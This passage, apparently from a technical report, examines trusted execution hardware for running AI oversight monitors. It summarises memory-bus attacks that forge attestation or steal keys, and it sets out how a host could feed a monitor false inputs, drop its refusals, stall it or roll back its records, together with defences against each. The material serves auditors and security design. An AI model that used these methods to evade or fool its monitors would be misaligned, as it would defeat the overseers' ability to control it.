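The researchers also tried their stolen Intel key on products in use. With dstack, a toolkit for running software in TDX virtual machines, they presented evidence from an Nvidia graphics processor in another computer as if it were their own. They passed Nvidia's attestation while running the workload without a TEE. An operator could likewise show an auditor valid evidence for the guard model while running an altered copy on an unprotected machine.

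Another target, the Secret network, runs confidential programs on a blockchain and shares one master key among the enclaves of all its machines. The team read a key from a single enclave and used it to obtain the master key. An auditor who gives every copy of the rule checker the same signing key runs the same risk. If each copy had its own key, an attack on one server would compromise only that server's approvals.

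### DDRop

TEE.fail could only read memory traffic, and it had to slow down the memory bus, a change that an operator's customers or an auditor might notice. DDRop, disclosed in September 2026, runs at full speed and changes what the processor reads. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) calls it the first active interposer attack on DDR5. The parts cost less than $200, not counting development and assembly.

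The interposer makes a memory module discard selected writes without alerting the processor, which later reads the old data as if it were current. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) say in *DDRop* that the attacker needs one brief visit to install the interposer and otherwise works entirely through the host's software. The attack relies on functions that hypervisors use to move protected memory, so it does not need a bug in the virtual machine.

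The most serious results are on Intel TDX. Trusted firmware normally fills a new page table with empty entries. When the interposer drops those writes, the table keeps entries that the attacker prepared, and the attacker's own virtual machine can then reach any physical address. The researchers used this in two ways:

- They switched a victim's virtual machine to debug mode, read its memory and restored the original data. Each attempt to set the debug flag had a 50 per cent chance of success. The victim's attestation status did not change. This works only in TDX's default mode, which does not use cryptographic integrity tags.
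- They gave a malicious virtual machine the launch measurement of a legitimate one, and the TDX firmware then issued a valid report with the false measurement. This works in the default mode and also with the tags.

De Meulemeester and colleagues claim that DDRop can interfere with protected virtual machines on SEV-SNP, but they claim forged attestation only for TDX. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* describes the impact on SEV-SNP as "more limited". Server SGX is affected because it also lacks freshness. The two demonstrations on TDX are not evidence that the same attacks work on SGX, which lacks the kind of page tables the researchers attacked.

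Even a limited ability to make a monitor read old data can matter. If the rule checker's record that it has suspended an agent never reaches memory, the agent may carry on. How reliably an attacker could target such a record in an unmodified monitor is less clear than the results on TDX.

| Attack | Access | Server SGX | SEV-SNP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | Memory module, once; host software | Stopped by the startup check | False attestation report |
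| Battering RAM | Active interposer; host software | Enclave data read; memory open to changes | False attestation report |
| WireTap | Passive interposer; host software | Attestation key extracted | Not attacked |
| TEE.fail | Passive interposer; host software | Provisioning key extracted; reports forged | Signing keys of software in a virtual machine extracted |
| DDRop | Active interposer; host software | Affected by old data; no forged report claimed | Affected by old data; no forged report claimed |

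### The vendors' position and the researchers' reply

AMD plans no mitigation for TEE.fail, and Intel does not plan to issue CVE numbers for WireTap or Battering RAM. Organisations track security flaws by these numbers, so an auditor who relies on a CVE database to decide which machines are safe will not find either attack there. According to SC Media, both companies consider physical attacks, including DDRop, out of scope.

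Intel suggests one technical defence, the optional integrity mode on some newer Xeon processors, which can help against attacks that redirect addresses, such as Battering RAM. But Battering RAM was specific to third-generation Xeon machines with DDR4, according to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025). Those processors do not have the mode, so their owners would have to buy a new server to use it.

On the new server, the integrity mode would not stop TEE.fail, which reads memory without changing it. It would also be a weak defence against DDRop, because the tags do not depend on a counter. When a write goes missing, the old data and its old tag still match. This agrees with the result on TDX, where the researchers forged a launch measurement with the tags in use.

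Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them microcode could not change the memory encryption engine, so an update cannot repair the encryption itself. The researchers expect attacks through the bus to remain possible for the foreseeable future. They call for research into encryption that covers large memories without always producing the same ciphertext for the same data at the same address.

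The vendors excluded physical attacks in advance, which the researchers do not dispute, but they object that many customers use TEEs for exactly the situation the vendors exclude. Chuang and colleagues point out that server TEEs rely on the data centre's operator for physical security, while many applications adopt them to avoid having to trust the operator. De Meulemeester and colleagues add that confidential computing is supposed to protect data even from the cloud provider, whose technicians can reach the racks. They also mention tampering during delivery and government-compelled access.

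This objection is strongest when an AI company owns the servers that run its monitor. The $1,000 cost of the equipment would not deter the company, because the server itself costs far more.

### TrustZone

TrustZone's base design leaves external memory unencrypted, so an attacker on the bus can read the rule checker's signing key as it passes and, with active equipment, replace the rule list. The address space controller cannot prevent this because it sits on the processor's side of the bus and only checks requests from the chip.

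The memory bus is often harder to reach on phones and small boards than on servers. Their memory is usually soldered in place, and many phones stack it directly on top of the processor, which leaves no socket for an interposer. An attacker therefore needs more skill, but a device maker could build the connection in at the factory.

A better defence is to keep secrets in memory on the processor chip, because data there never crosses the external bus. This memory is often no larger than a few hundred kilobytes. OP-TEE can run from it, encrypting any pages that do not fit and storing them in external memory with a check for changes. The whole 4 MB rule checker would not fit on the chip, but its signing key and its count of refused requests would. The signing routine's temporary values would also have to stay on the chip, since they can reveal the key.

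Many Cortex-M microcontrollers have all their working memory on the chip, so they have no external memory bus to attack. They are usually too small for the 4 MB checker, but a short list of limits for a motor or valve may fit.

Some makers also encrypt external memory, which stops an attacker from reading the key directly. Any further protection depends on the design. If the same data always gives the same ciphertext and the chip does not check for old data, the device has the weaknesses of server SGX and SEV-SNP. If the data sheet describes memory only as "encrypted", an auditor has to ask the maker about both points.

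### Where the machine is and who guards it

An attestation key extracted from one machine works on any other. Suppose an AI company buys a single Xeon server and extracts its provisioning key. When the auditor sends a random number, an ordinary program on an ordinary computer can produce a report containing that number, a hash of the program's own public key, the agreed measurement, the latest firmware version and a flag showing that debug mode is off. The report passes every check, so the auditor sends the signing key to this program, believing it to be the rule checker.

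Rezabek (2026) traces the problem to the attestation report, which certifies the processor model, the microcode version and the state at launch, but gives no evidence of where the processor is. To account for physical attacks, a verifier therefore also needs evidence of the processor's location.

*Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes linking attestation to a cloud provider's own records of its hardware by combining the attestation report with evidence from the server's TPM chip. The design ensures that both come from the same physical machine, even if the host's software is hostile. The paper reports practical overhead in tests on Intel TDX servers in Google Cloud.

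Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* explains that this design has two roots of trust, the chip's manufacturer and the data centre's operator, so the verifier can reject a genuine processor that is outside the data centre. Flashbots, which develops software for the Ethereum blockchain, has also made its own verifier check that a machine is in Google Cloud. Security still depends on the operator, however, because a dishonest technician there could install an interposer.

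The similarly named Proof of Cloud Alliance instead uses a public register that links the hardware identities of SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP machines to the facilities where they run, according to zkVerify (2025), a member. Several members check and sign each entry, and no member can change the register alone. An entry reflects only the last check, so it would not show if someone later moved the machine or tampered with it.

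Intel also lets platform owners use certificates to show which machines they control. According to Flashbots, Intel has announced a newer scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsement, specifically in response to physical attacks.

How much proof of location helps oversight depends on who owns the data centre. If an AI company rents its servers from an independent cloud provider, the proof shows that the monitor is in the provider's custody and out of the company's reach. If the company owns the data centre, it shows only that the monitor is in the custody of the company under oversight.

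In the second case, the auditor needs control over particular machines. Chuang and colleagues suggest listing approved processors in places known to be secure and having the verifier refuse to give secrets to any others. The auditor could choose the server, inspect its memory sockets, record the processor's identity and lock the rack. On SEV-SNP, this approach requires reports signed with the chip's own key, the VCEK.

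The list limits the problem to a few machines, but their keys can still be stolen. A key copied before the inspection would still produce reports under an approved identity, so the auditor should prefer a new processor to one the company has already used. If someone later opens the rack without explanation, the auditor has to take that processor off the list and replace every signing key it received. Removing the interposer is not enough, because someone may already have copied the processor's own key.

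## What the isolated code can see, withhold and stop

Even if none of these attacks succeeds and the rule checker runs exactly as the auditor approved it, the host on a server still delivers the checker's inputs, carries its outputs, stores its files and decides when it runs. The operator can therefore give the checker false inputs, bypass it, block its outputs or stop it from running, even though he cannot alter it. How much this matters depends on what the checker controls, which might be a key that the AI system's tools require or the only connection to a motor.

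### Inputs

An SGX enclave can reach devices only through the untrusted operating system (*Aurora*, 2018). A SEV-SNP virtual machine normally receives network and disk data in pages it shares with the hypervisor. With either technology, the host can drop, delay, repeat, reorder or invent messages.

Suppose the rule checker lets an AI agent delete a database only if the backup service has reported a good backup. The service reports success on Monday and failure on Tuesday. An operator who wants the deletion approved on Tuesday evening has several options:

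| What the host does | Defence |
|---|---|
| Invents a report of success | The backup service signs its reports |
| Repeats or reorders old reports | Each signed report contains a sequence number |
| Withholds Tuesday's report | The checker sends the service a random number and accepts only a report that contains it |
| Reads the reports and drops the unwelcome ones | The service sends them over a TLS connection that ends inside the TEE |

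Sequence numbers reveal a missing report only when a later one arrives, so they do not help if the host withholds the newest. The random number stops the host from passing off an old report as the newest, because Monday's report cannot contain a number that the checker chose on Tuesday. The host can still block the reply, but then the checker has no proof of a good backup and refuses the deletion.

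Some rules also need a clock, such as one that rejects reports more than an hour old. According to Asad and colleagues, recent AMD processors offer an optional time counter that the hypervisor cannot skew. A monitor in a SEV-SNP virtual machine can use it to measure elapsed time.

None of this helps if the sender is wrong or dishonest. Forough and colleagues point out that a tool with valid attestation can still return harmful instructions. An operator's own software could also describe a harmless command to the checker and then carry out a different one.

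Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, proposes a partial remedy for AI agents that use online services. The program that launches the agent, rather than the AI model, reads the destination of each request from the live network connection and supplies it. A hijacked model can still request an action, but it cannot misstate where the request is going. This does not protect against an operator who controls the launching program. To protect against the operator, the checker has to sign the exact command, and the tool must carry out only what the signature covers.

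The check can be stricter if the right action is known in advance. In *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026), the operator registers a hash of the intended document before the agent reads anything from outside. If the agent later submits a different document for signing, the system rejects it in under a millisecond, without calling a language model.

### Outputs

A monitor that only gives advice has no effect if the operator ignores it. It can block an action if it holds something the action requires, usually a signing key or a password.

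Commercial services already work this way. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes Turnkey, which keeps signing keys in a TEE and applies rules when it signs, such as a list of permitted destinations, a maximum value and a limit on the number of transactions. The agent never has the key, so an attacker who hijacks the agent still has to get past these rules. In Omega, the system in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025), the monitor is a policy engine that receives each tool call and either forwards it or returns an error.

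The rule checker can control a payment service in the same way. For each payment, the service issues a single-use random number. The program that runs the agent sends this number to the checker with the proposed payment.

To approve a payment, the checker signs the amount, the recipient, the random number and an expiry time. The payment service verifies the signature and pays. If the host changes the amount, the signature no longer matches and the service rejects the approval. The service also rejects a second copy of an approval, because the random number has already been used, and any approval the host holds back past its expiry time.

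When the checker refuses a payment, it records the refusal and returns a signed refusal message. The host can discard this message, but the service will not pay without approval. The host can also try again with a slightly different payment, so the checker counts refusals.

If the payment service receives no answer from the checker, the host may have stopped the checker, dropped the request or lost the reply. The service cannot determine which happened, but it does not pay in any of these cases because it requires a valid approval.

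If the service instead paid after 30 seconds without an answer, the host could turn every refusal into an approval by discarding it and waiting, even if the checker worked perfectly. *Gyokuro* (2026), a design for testing privately whether a database contains an item, follows the safer rule of not treating a missing answer as approval. Halting its TEE stops a counter from advancing, and the client can then never receive a positive answer.

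The same principle lets a monitor on a server stop a running agent. The checker can issue permissions that last five minutes and renew them while the agent behaves. If the host kills the checker, the agent can continue for at most five minutes. Commands that make a system safer, such as switching off a pump, should not need approval, because the host could otherwise keep the pump running by stopping the checker.

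This arrangement fails if the agent can reach the tools another way. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers that connect AI agents to tools. It found that 88 per cent require credentials and 53 per cent rely on fixed keys or personal access tokens, which work for anyone who copies them. In a 2025 attack on the Nx software package, malicious versions collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. The tools' owners therefore have to cancel all older credentials before the rule checker takes over. Even then, the checker cannot control actions that need no credential, such as editing a local file.

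Ganesan has not yet built the full design, and its threat model excludes attackers with administrator rights on a developer's machine. The design detects interference by these attackers instead of preventing it. The signing program records every approval and refusal and sends a signed heartbeat, a regular message showing that it is running. An administrator can stop the program, but others can then prove that heartbeats are missing.

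### Running time

The host decides when an SGX enclave or a SEV-SNP virtual machine runs, and can slow either down without stopping it. In *Ringmaster*, Habeeb, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a hostile kernel that changes a program's response time by handling page faults late. They doubt that SGX will ever guarantee response times, because enclaves depend on the untrusted kernel for scheduling and page tables.

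A late answer can be as bad as a wrong one when the code controls a machine, whereas in a payment it is only inconvenient. *You Can't Always Check What You Wanted* (2023), a paper on checking commands to physical devices, gives the example of a car that has to detect a collision and deploy its airbags within 60 milliseconds. Doing nothing can also be unsafe, since a drone that receives no commands may hit an obstacle.

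TrustZone can give a monitor processor time without the main operating system's consent. A watchdog for a robot's motor could work as follows:

1. At startup, the secure world sets a timer that Linux cannot change, and reserves the serial port that leads to the motor controller.
2. Every 10 milliseconds, the timer interrupts Linux, whatever Linux is doing, and the processor switches to the secure world.
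3. The rule checker reads the sensors it controls and the latest command from Linux.
4. If the command is permitted, the checker passes it to the motor controller. If it is forbidden or missing, the checker sends a safe command, such as "stop".

Linux can request movements but has no direct connection to the motor, so the secure world can cut off the motor even if an AI agent has root access to Linux.

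Habeeb and colleagues tested this approach on a drone whose Raspberry Pi 4B planned the route and sent commands to a separate autopilot. Without protection, any program on the Pi could crash the drone by ordering the autopilot to switch off the motors. An attacker could also make the drone fail an obstacle-avoidance test by killing the route planner in mid-flight. When the planner ran in isolation and controlled both the serial link and the distance sensor, the researchers could not make the drone hit the obstacle, even by crashing Linux.

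The result depends on the board as well as the processor:

| What the board needs | What Linux could do without it |
|---|---|
| Access control for memory | Change the monitor |
| Access control for devices, with secure interrupts | Send commands to the motor directly, or hide sensor signals from the monitor |
| A timer whose interrupts Linux cannot block | Keep the processor and never let the monitor run |
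| Separate control of power, clock speed and voltage | Slow the processor down or switch it off |

The Raspberry Pi 4B lacks an address space controller, so it does not meet the first requirement through TrustZone. The researchers used nested page tables instead, as a hypervisor would. Their flights are good evidence that a small trusted system can keep control when Linux fails, but they don't show that every board with a TrustZone processor can do so. A buyer has to ask the board's maker about each row of the table.

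The motor's connection also affects how much code the secure world needs. Drivers for simple links such as serial ports are often small, according to Habeeb and colleagues, so including one adds little code. A motor on a more complex connection, such as USB, would need a larger driver. No software can act once the whole board loses power, so a motor that is safe when still should stop by itself when it no longer receives commands.

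On Cortex-M microcontrollers, only the secure world can assign interrupts to each world, and a high-priority secure interrupt pauses normal-world code, as *Provable Execution in Real-Time Embedded Systems* (2025) describes. *Resolving Conflicts Between RTOS Timekeeping and Uninterruptable Trusted Computing* (2026) explains that many small operating systems keep time by counting a regular interrupt. If secure code blocks interrupts for too long, tasks run late and the system's clock falls behind. A slow watchdog could disturb the motor control it supervises, so its checks have to be short.

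*Protecting Actuators in Safety-Critical IoT Systems from Control Spoofing Attacks* (2019) already considered using TrustZone to guard physical devices against false commands. Yet Habeeb and colleagues found few real products that use a TEE to guarantee running time. Most products with a TEE seem to use it for secure startup and cryptography.

### Stored state

A monitor that restarts has to read its records from storage that the host controls. *MammothDP* (2026) describes how a host can exploit this to get around a privacy limit. A TEE answers queries about private data until it has used up a fixed privacy budget, and it saves the remaining budget to disk after each answer. If the host restarts the TEE with an older file, the TEE uses the same budget again. The host can get around the rule checker's limit of ten refusals in the same way, by restoring a file from when the count was two.

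TEE programs usually seal such files, meaning they encrypt them with a key that only the same program can obtain. *Chimera* (2026) notes that sealing protects integrity but not freshness, and that SGX, SEV and TrustZone all lack built-in protection against this attack. Checking the whole disk does not help because, according to *Securing Filesystems for Confidential Computing* (2026), the data and its integrity tags still match if the host restores a complete old copy. The host can also start two monitors from the same copy and send different requests to each.

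The usual defence is a monotonic counter, a number outside the host's control that can only go up. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2025) describes how earlier systems use one. The program hashes its current records, joins the hash to the counter's value, and signs the result. After a restart, it compares the value in the saved file with the counter and rejects the file if its value is lower.

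The checker should update the counter and save its records before it sends an answer, because the host can crash it at any moment. If the checker sends a refusal before saving the new count, the host can learn the answer, crash the checker and try again without the first attempt being counted.

A crash after the counter is updated but before the file is saved leaves an old file with a new counter. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) points out that the program cannot distinguish this from an attack. The cautious response is to refuse all commands until the auditor investigates, but then an ordinary power cut could put the monitor out of service.

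| Where the latest value is kept | Suitable for | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| SGX's own counter | Some older SGX processors | Slow, with a limited number of uses |
| TPM chip | Servers and PCs | Slow, wears out, and belongs to one machine |
| Replay-protected storage (RPMB) | Phones and boards with eMMC storage chips | Belongs to one device |
| Remote counter | Any TEE with a network connection | A network round trip for each update |
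| Remote log | Any TEE with a network connection | Prevents nothing unless the monitor consults it at startup |

*Trust Management as a Service* (2020) cites measurements of 4 to 17 updates per second for SGX's counters and reports 13 from its own test. A rule checker that updated such a counter for every command could handle at most 17 commands per second. If it updated the counter only for refusals, ordinary commands would not have to wait. In the paper's own system, programs report the state of their files to one trusted service, and only that service needs the hardware counter.

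*CRISP* (2024) compares the hardware options and prefers RPMB, a small area of an eMMC storage chip, because it lasts much longer and responds faster than the alternatives. This makes it a natural choice for a monitor on a TrustZone device.

SEV-SNP has no built-in counter. Burke and colleagues suggest adding a TPM, a separate security module or a remote service. *CVM-Store* (2026), a storage system for confidential virtual machines, keeps counters with an outside party rather than on the host, which is the suspected attacker. That party also has to verify which virtual machine is making the request, or the host could attach a valid counter to a modified monitor. Updating the counter after every write limits the host to undoing one write at most. Batching updates saves time, but if the counter is updated only once every hundred decisions, the host could erase almost a hundred of them.

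For outside oversight, the auditor is the obvious choice to run the remote counter. The monitor then cannot restart without the auditor's service, so an outage of that service would also stop the AI system's tools.

A remote log has a different purpose, which is to show afterwards what the monitor did. In Ganesan's design, each record contains a hash of the previous one, and each approval carries the latest hash. Every service that receives an approval therefore has evidence of the log's state at that time, so the operator cannot quietly delete earlier records. Burke and colleagues add that a program under audit should not write its own evidence, so their system leaves the log to a separate trusted component. Their system also lets operators deliberately return to an older version, for example after a faulty update to the rule list, but only with authorisation and a permanent record.

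### Accelerators

A guard model runs much faster on a graphics processor (GPU), but its weights and the conversations it reads then leave the processor's TEE. To keep them protected, the virtual machine has to verify the GPU and secure the link to it. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *ENCLAVEX*, describe the procedure for Nvidia's H100 generation:

1. The virtual machine sends the GPU a random number.
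2. The GPU returns a report that contains the number and measurements of its firmware and state. It signs the report with a key whose certificates lead back to Nvidia.
3. The virtual machine checks the certificates, asks Nvidia whether it has revoked any of them, and compares the measurements with Nvidia's published values.
4. The two sides agree on a key and use it to encrypt and authenticate all traffic between them.

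The auditor has to confirm that the virtual machine's measured software performs these checks and refuses to load the guard model if they fail. Otherwise, an operator could use an ordinary GPU, read every conversation and alter the verdicts.

Published overheads vary widely. Forough and colleagues cite tests on the H100 in which throughput fell by 4 to 8 per cent. Schambach and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter model, the same size as the guard model, on the newer H200. They found a throughput overhead of 62.8 per cent for single requests and 35.0 per cent for batches of 64. They used Intel TDX, so the figures for SEV-SNP may differ.

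For a guard model that answers with one word, the time to the first token is a better guide. The overhead on that measure was 38.3 per cent for inputs of 32 tokens and 11.2 per cent for inputs of 1,024 tokens. The lower figure is probably more relevant, because a guard model usually reads long conversations.

Schambach and colleagues also warn about administrators who can access the inside of the virtual machine. Many companies manage their software with Kubernetes, whose administrators can open a command line in a confidential virtual machine and read its contents. The researchers' system gives secrets only to a program that has itself passed attestation, and disables the functions for copying its memory. An auditor could also require a virtual machine that offers no such access.

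As of 2026, SEV-SNP is the only one of the three technologies that extends naturally to a GPU, and Omega already combines it with an H100. Asad and colleagues describe a newer feature, Trusted I/O, which lets a verified device read and write a virtual machine's private memory directly, without the shared buffer that slows large transfers. The processor, the device and the virtual machine's software must all support it, and the attestation report shows whether it is active.

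An SGX enclave cannot include a GPU. The H100's confidential mode relies on a confidential virtual machine, so Intel customers would use TDX for that. SGX users could instead let an unprotected GPU do the heavy calculations and have the enclave verify the results, as a system called Slalom does, according to Forough and colleagues. This could protect the guard model's verdicts from tampering with modest overhead.

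Other designs keep only the most sensitive parts of a model in the TEE and run the rest on an ordinary GPU. One common version reused secret values to save time. Forough and colleagues cite a 2026 attack on it that recovered the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model in about six minutes.

TrustZone cannot extend the secure world to a separate GPU. Forough and colleagues consider it suitable for small models that run entirely on the device's main processor. TrustZone might therefore suit the classifier, but not the guard model.

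## Where each technology is sold, and for how long it is supported

All three technologies are still available in late 2026, but Intel has set an end date for SGX. For SEV-SNP and TrustZone, the main restriction is how much of the protected software the cloud provider or device maker lets customers replace.

| | SGX | SEV-SNP | TrustZone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | Xeon Scalable, Xeon Max, Xeon 6 and 6+, Xeon D, some Xeon E | EPYC server line from the third generation | Cortex-A; newer Cortex-M designs if the chip maker includes it |
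| Cloud services | IBM Cloud; also Azure, Alibaba Cloud and OVH as of 2022 | Azure, Google Cloud, AWS | Not designed for rented servers |
| Edge products | Xeon D in network and industrial equipment | EPYC Embedded | Phones, single-board computers, microcontrollers |
| Software to build on | Intel's SDK, Gramine, SCONE | Ordinary Linux, COCONUT-SVSM | OP-TEE, Trusted Firmware-A and Trusted Firmware-M |
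| Outlook | Last new generation due in 2027, support into the early 2030s | AMD specified a further addition in 2026 | Remains part of Arm's architecture |

### SGX

Intel dropped SGX from its mainstream client processors after the 10th generation, so a new laptop or desktop cannot run an SGX enclave. Intel's data sheets list SGX as deprecated for the 11th generation, although *Intel SGX deprecation review*, an article posted to a programming mailing list, dates the change to the 12th.

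Intel still offers SGX on a wide range of server processors. It describes the Xeon D line as suited to places with little space or power, so a factory could run the rule checker in an enclave close to the machines it supervises. Xeon Max has very fast memory on the processor package, which would help the guard model, but an enclave gets little benefit from it because the enclave page cache has to be in ordinary DDR memory.

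The older Xeon E models may interest a buyer who wants client SGX's stronger memory encryption. The E-2288G, which Lutsch and colleagues used as their client machine, supports DCAP, so it does not need the attestation service that Intel closed in 2025. But Intel launched it in 2019, so a buyer should first ask how much longer it will get security updates.

On 9 October 2026, Intel announced that Diamond Rapids, its next Xeon generation, will be the last to support SGX. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel will provide security updates and support for existing platforms into the early 2030s. Benchmark.pl's *Intel mówi "dość”. Ta technologia przechodzi na emeryturę*, published on the day of the announcement, says that customers have several years to prepare.

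Diamond Rapids is not on sale yet. ServeTheHome's *Intel Xeon 7 Diamond Rapids Now Slated for 2027* confirms the 2027 launch year, and Tom's Hardware's *Intel Diamond Rapids shows signs of life in SC26 demo* describes only sample chips at a trade show in November 2026. Its writer expects a launch in the second quarter of 2027. A server bought then would have perhaps three to six years of support, depending on what Intel means by "early 2030s".

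Intel has also cancelled the smaller version of Diamond Rapids, with eight memory channels, and kept only the one with sixteen. This makes the last SGX generation a poor match for a 4 MB rule checker, and a team that wants a modest server will probably have to buy Xeon 6 or older. But because Diamond Rapids lacks Hyper-Threading, a hostile program cannot spy on an enclave by running on the same core at the same time.

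Intel says it made the decision because customers prefer to protect whole virtual machines. According to Tom's Hardware, Intel says TDX is easier to deploy and scales better, and Intel does not cite security problems. LeMagIT's *Processeurs : Intel annonce la fin de son chiffrement historique* (2026) interprets the decision as an implicit admission that AMD had made the better choice for hosting companies. Both explanations are consistent with the extra work SGX requires of developers, which a cloud provider cannot do for its customers.

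Intel gave little warning in its earlier statements. In a support article last reviewed in January 2022, it said it had no plans to deprecate SGX on Xeon Scalable processors. When Intel launched TDX with its fourth-generation Xeons, SecurityWeek reported that TDX was not a replacement for SGX. As late as June 2026, Intel's *Computex 2026 Data Center Group Press Deck* (2026) advertised "market leading" SGX and TDX on the new Xeon 6+. A project that needs SGX until 2032 should therefore get the support date in writing.

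Besides microcode, support has to include the Intel online service that provides the certificates and revocation lists a verifier needs. Intel changes this service from time to time. Intel forum moderator Scott_R_Intel announced that versions 2 and 3 of its programming interface would close on 30 April 2026, six months later than first planned. An auditor whose software still used them had to move to version 4, even if nothing had changed on the monitored server.

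Complaints about the supply of SGX hardware began before the phase-out. Sakkinen, a Linux developer who has maintained the kernel's SGX code, complains that Intel produced only one generation of small, cheap computers with SGX for developers. He argues that Linux should refuse to support such processor features unless the manufacturer guarantees affordable test machines, and he makes the same complaint about SEV-SNP and TDX. The shortage also affects oversight, because an independent researcher who wants to test a monitor's enclave may have to rent or buy a server.

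Some users left SGX before Intel's announcement. Phala, which runs confidential programs for blockchain users, decided to move to TDX and Nvidia's confidential graphics processors after the WireTap attack, reasoning that forged reports destroy trust in the whole network. But TEE.fail later made it possible to forge TDX reports too, so the move did not solve that problem.

### SEV-SNP

AMD has supported SEV-SNP in all its main EPYC server generations since the third, and it sells embedded EPYC processors for equipment such as network appliances and industrial computers. Microsoft was an early adopter, according to AIwire (2023). *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (Li, 2025) names Azure and Google Cloud as providers of both SEV-SNP and TDX. AWS introduced SEV-SNP in 2023, at first on three families of virtual machines in its Ohio and Ireland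 regions.

Customers of these clouds can normally choose the operating system but not the guest firmware that starts it. The launch digest always covers the firmware but does not always cover the kernel. If the provider's firmware loads the kernel from a virtual disk, as on AWS, two virtual machines with different kernels can have the same digest. The auditor would then see a correct value even if the company had replaced the rule checker.

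AWS publishes the source code of its firmware. An auditor can rebuild it and calculate the expected digest, but needs further evidence for the kernel and the disk. Google signs reference values for its firmware. On Azure, Microsoft's software at privilege level 0 provides a virtual TPM, which extends the evidence to the kernel if the auditor trusts that software.

On its own server, a company can supply any guest firmware. It can also have the launch measurement cover the kernel, so the auditor needs to check only one digest. It can do the same on a rented physical server if the hosting company has enabled SEV-SNP in the board firmware. But in both cases, the company that runs the monitor also controls the hypervisor, so the auditor loses the separation that an independent cloud provider offers.

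### TrustZone and access to the secure world

TrustZone is by far the most widely available of the three, found in nearly every phone and in most boards with a Cortex-A processor. Among microcontrollers, it is an option in designs such as the Cortex-M23, M33, M55 and M85, but older designs such as the M4 and M7 lack it. However, a third party usually needs the device maker's permission to install a monitor.

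In the factory, the device maker typically writes a hash of its public key into one-time fuses on the chip. Every signature check at startup then depends on the maker's key. An auditor with root access to Linux can install a client program for the rule checker, but the checker itself will not load in the secure world.

Suppose the auditor wants to run the rule checker in a delivery robot. There are three main ways to get it into the secure world:

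- The robot maker signs the auditor's application. This works on existing products if the maker can update them, but the maker can also delay a new version or sign a different one.
- The auditor buys boards with blank fuses, writes its own key and hands them to the robot maker. NXP's i.MX 8 processors and Nvidia's Jetson modules let the buyer do this, and both can run OP-TEE.
- The auditor programs a blank microcontroller with TrustZone, locks the secure half and leaves the normal half to the robot maker. On most such chips, only a cut-down checker would fit.

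With the second and third options, the robot maker cannot replace the monitor through software. But the auditor takes on a manufacturer's duties and must sign every fix for the early firmware or the trusted operating system. If the auditor loses the private key, nobody can update that firmware unless the chip has a spare key slot. If an attacker steals the key, they can sign a false monitor for every board that accepts that key.

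Renting or buying a server with SGX or SEV-SNP does not require this kind of agreement. On current SGX servers, any developer can load an enclave if the machine's owner allows it. Intel does not approve the code, and AMD does not approve the contents of confidential virtual machines. For an outside organisation with a small budget, this freedom may matter more than the number of devices that contain TrustZone.

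### Intel TDX

TDX isolates a whole virtual machine, which Intel calls a trust domain. IBM says requests to the hypervisor pass through the TDX module, Intel software that runs in a special processor mode and filters what leaves the virtual machine. According to Intel (2024), cloud previews began in early 2023 on selected fourth-generation Xeons, and TDX became generally available with the fifth generation. Tom's Hardware lists Alibaba Cloud, Google Cloud, IBM Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Volcano Cloud as current providers.

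In Li's pilot study, dozens of high school students with no experience of TEEs tried to rerun the calculations in published management papers on rented TDX machines. Most succeeded after a short introduction, at an average cost of $1.35 to $1.80 per paper, and failures usually came from missing files in the original packages. The study is good evidence that TDX is easy to deploy, but because the students ran existing programs, it doesn't show that a beginner could secure a monitor against a hostile operator.

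Moving the rule checker from an SGX enclave to TDX would add a guest kernel and guest firmware to its TCB, about 2.5 million lines if they are similar to those under SEV-SNP. The move would also add the TDX module, although Intel publishes its source code. An intruder with root access to the guest system could then read the checker's signing key.

*Конец эпохи SGX* (Antipov, 2026) warns that organisations using SGX to verify particular software components will have to reconsider their security design. Intel has published guidance on moving to TDX and confidential containers. A team could also keep its enclave and move to AMD processors if TEEVISOR is developed beyond a prototype.

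TDX still depends on SGX. In the procedure IBM describes, an SGX quoting enclave on the host signs the trust domain's report. Xeon generations after Diamond Rapids will need another way to sign it, and an auditor's verifier will probably have to change too. Intel has announced improved attestation, but Tom's Hardware reports no date for it.

TDX Connect is Intel's counterpart to AMD's Trusted I/O for a guard model that runs on a graphics processor. Xeon 6 has the necessary hardware, but in a 2025 post Intel expected operating systems and devices to support it only later that year. A buyer should therefore check that the processor, graphics card and software all work together with TDX Connect before relying on it.

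### Arm CCA

Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) also isolates virtual machines, which Arm calls realms. It adds a realm world alongside TrustZone's secure and normal worlds, and neither the hypervisor nor secure-world software can read a realm's memory. A third party could therefore run a monitor without putting it in the maker's secure world, although the maker's firmware would still be part of the TCB. Most development has been on simulators. Microsoft announced a server processor with CCA, the Cobalt 200, in November 2025. Customers cannot use the feature until the provider offers realms with attestation. Li counts only TDX and SEV-SNP as mature and widely available.

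### Maturity

Support in the standard Linux kernel is often a better measure of a technology's maturity than its years on the market, because without it, operators depend on a special kernel from the manufacturer or cloud provider and may get security fixes later.

| Technology | First available | Support in the standard Linux kernel |
|---|---|---|
| SGX | 2015; large servers in 2021 | Version 5.11 (2021) |
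| SEV-SNP | 2021 | Guest: 5.19 (2022); host: 6.11 (2024) |
| TrustZone | 2003 | OP-TEE driver: 4.12 (2017) |
| TDX | 2023, on selected clouds | Guest: 5.19 (2022); host: queued for 6.16 (2025) |
| Arm CCA | Processors only recently announced | Guest: 6.13 (2025) |

SEV-SNP was on sale for about three years before a standard Linux kernel could host it, and TDX for more than two. Phoronix's *Intel TDX Support For KVM Finally Expected To Debut In Mainline Linux* describes the TDX work as drawn out. A company that runs its own SEV-SNP or TDX servers therefore relies on fairly new host software, even if the processors are several years old.

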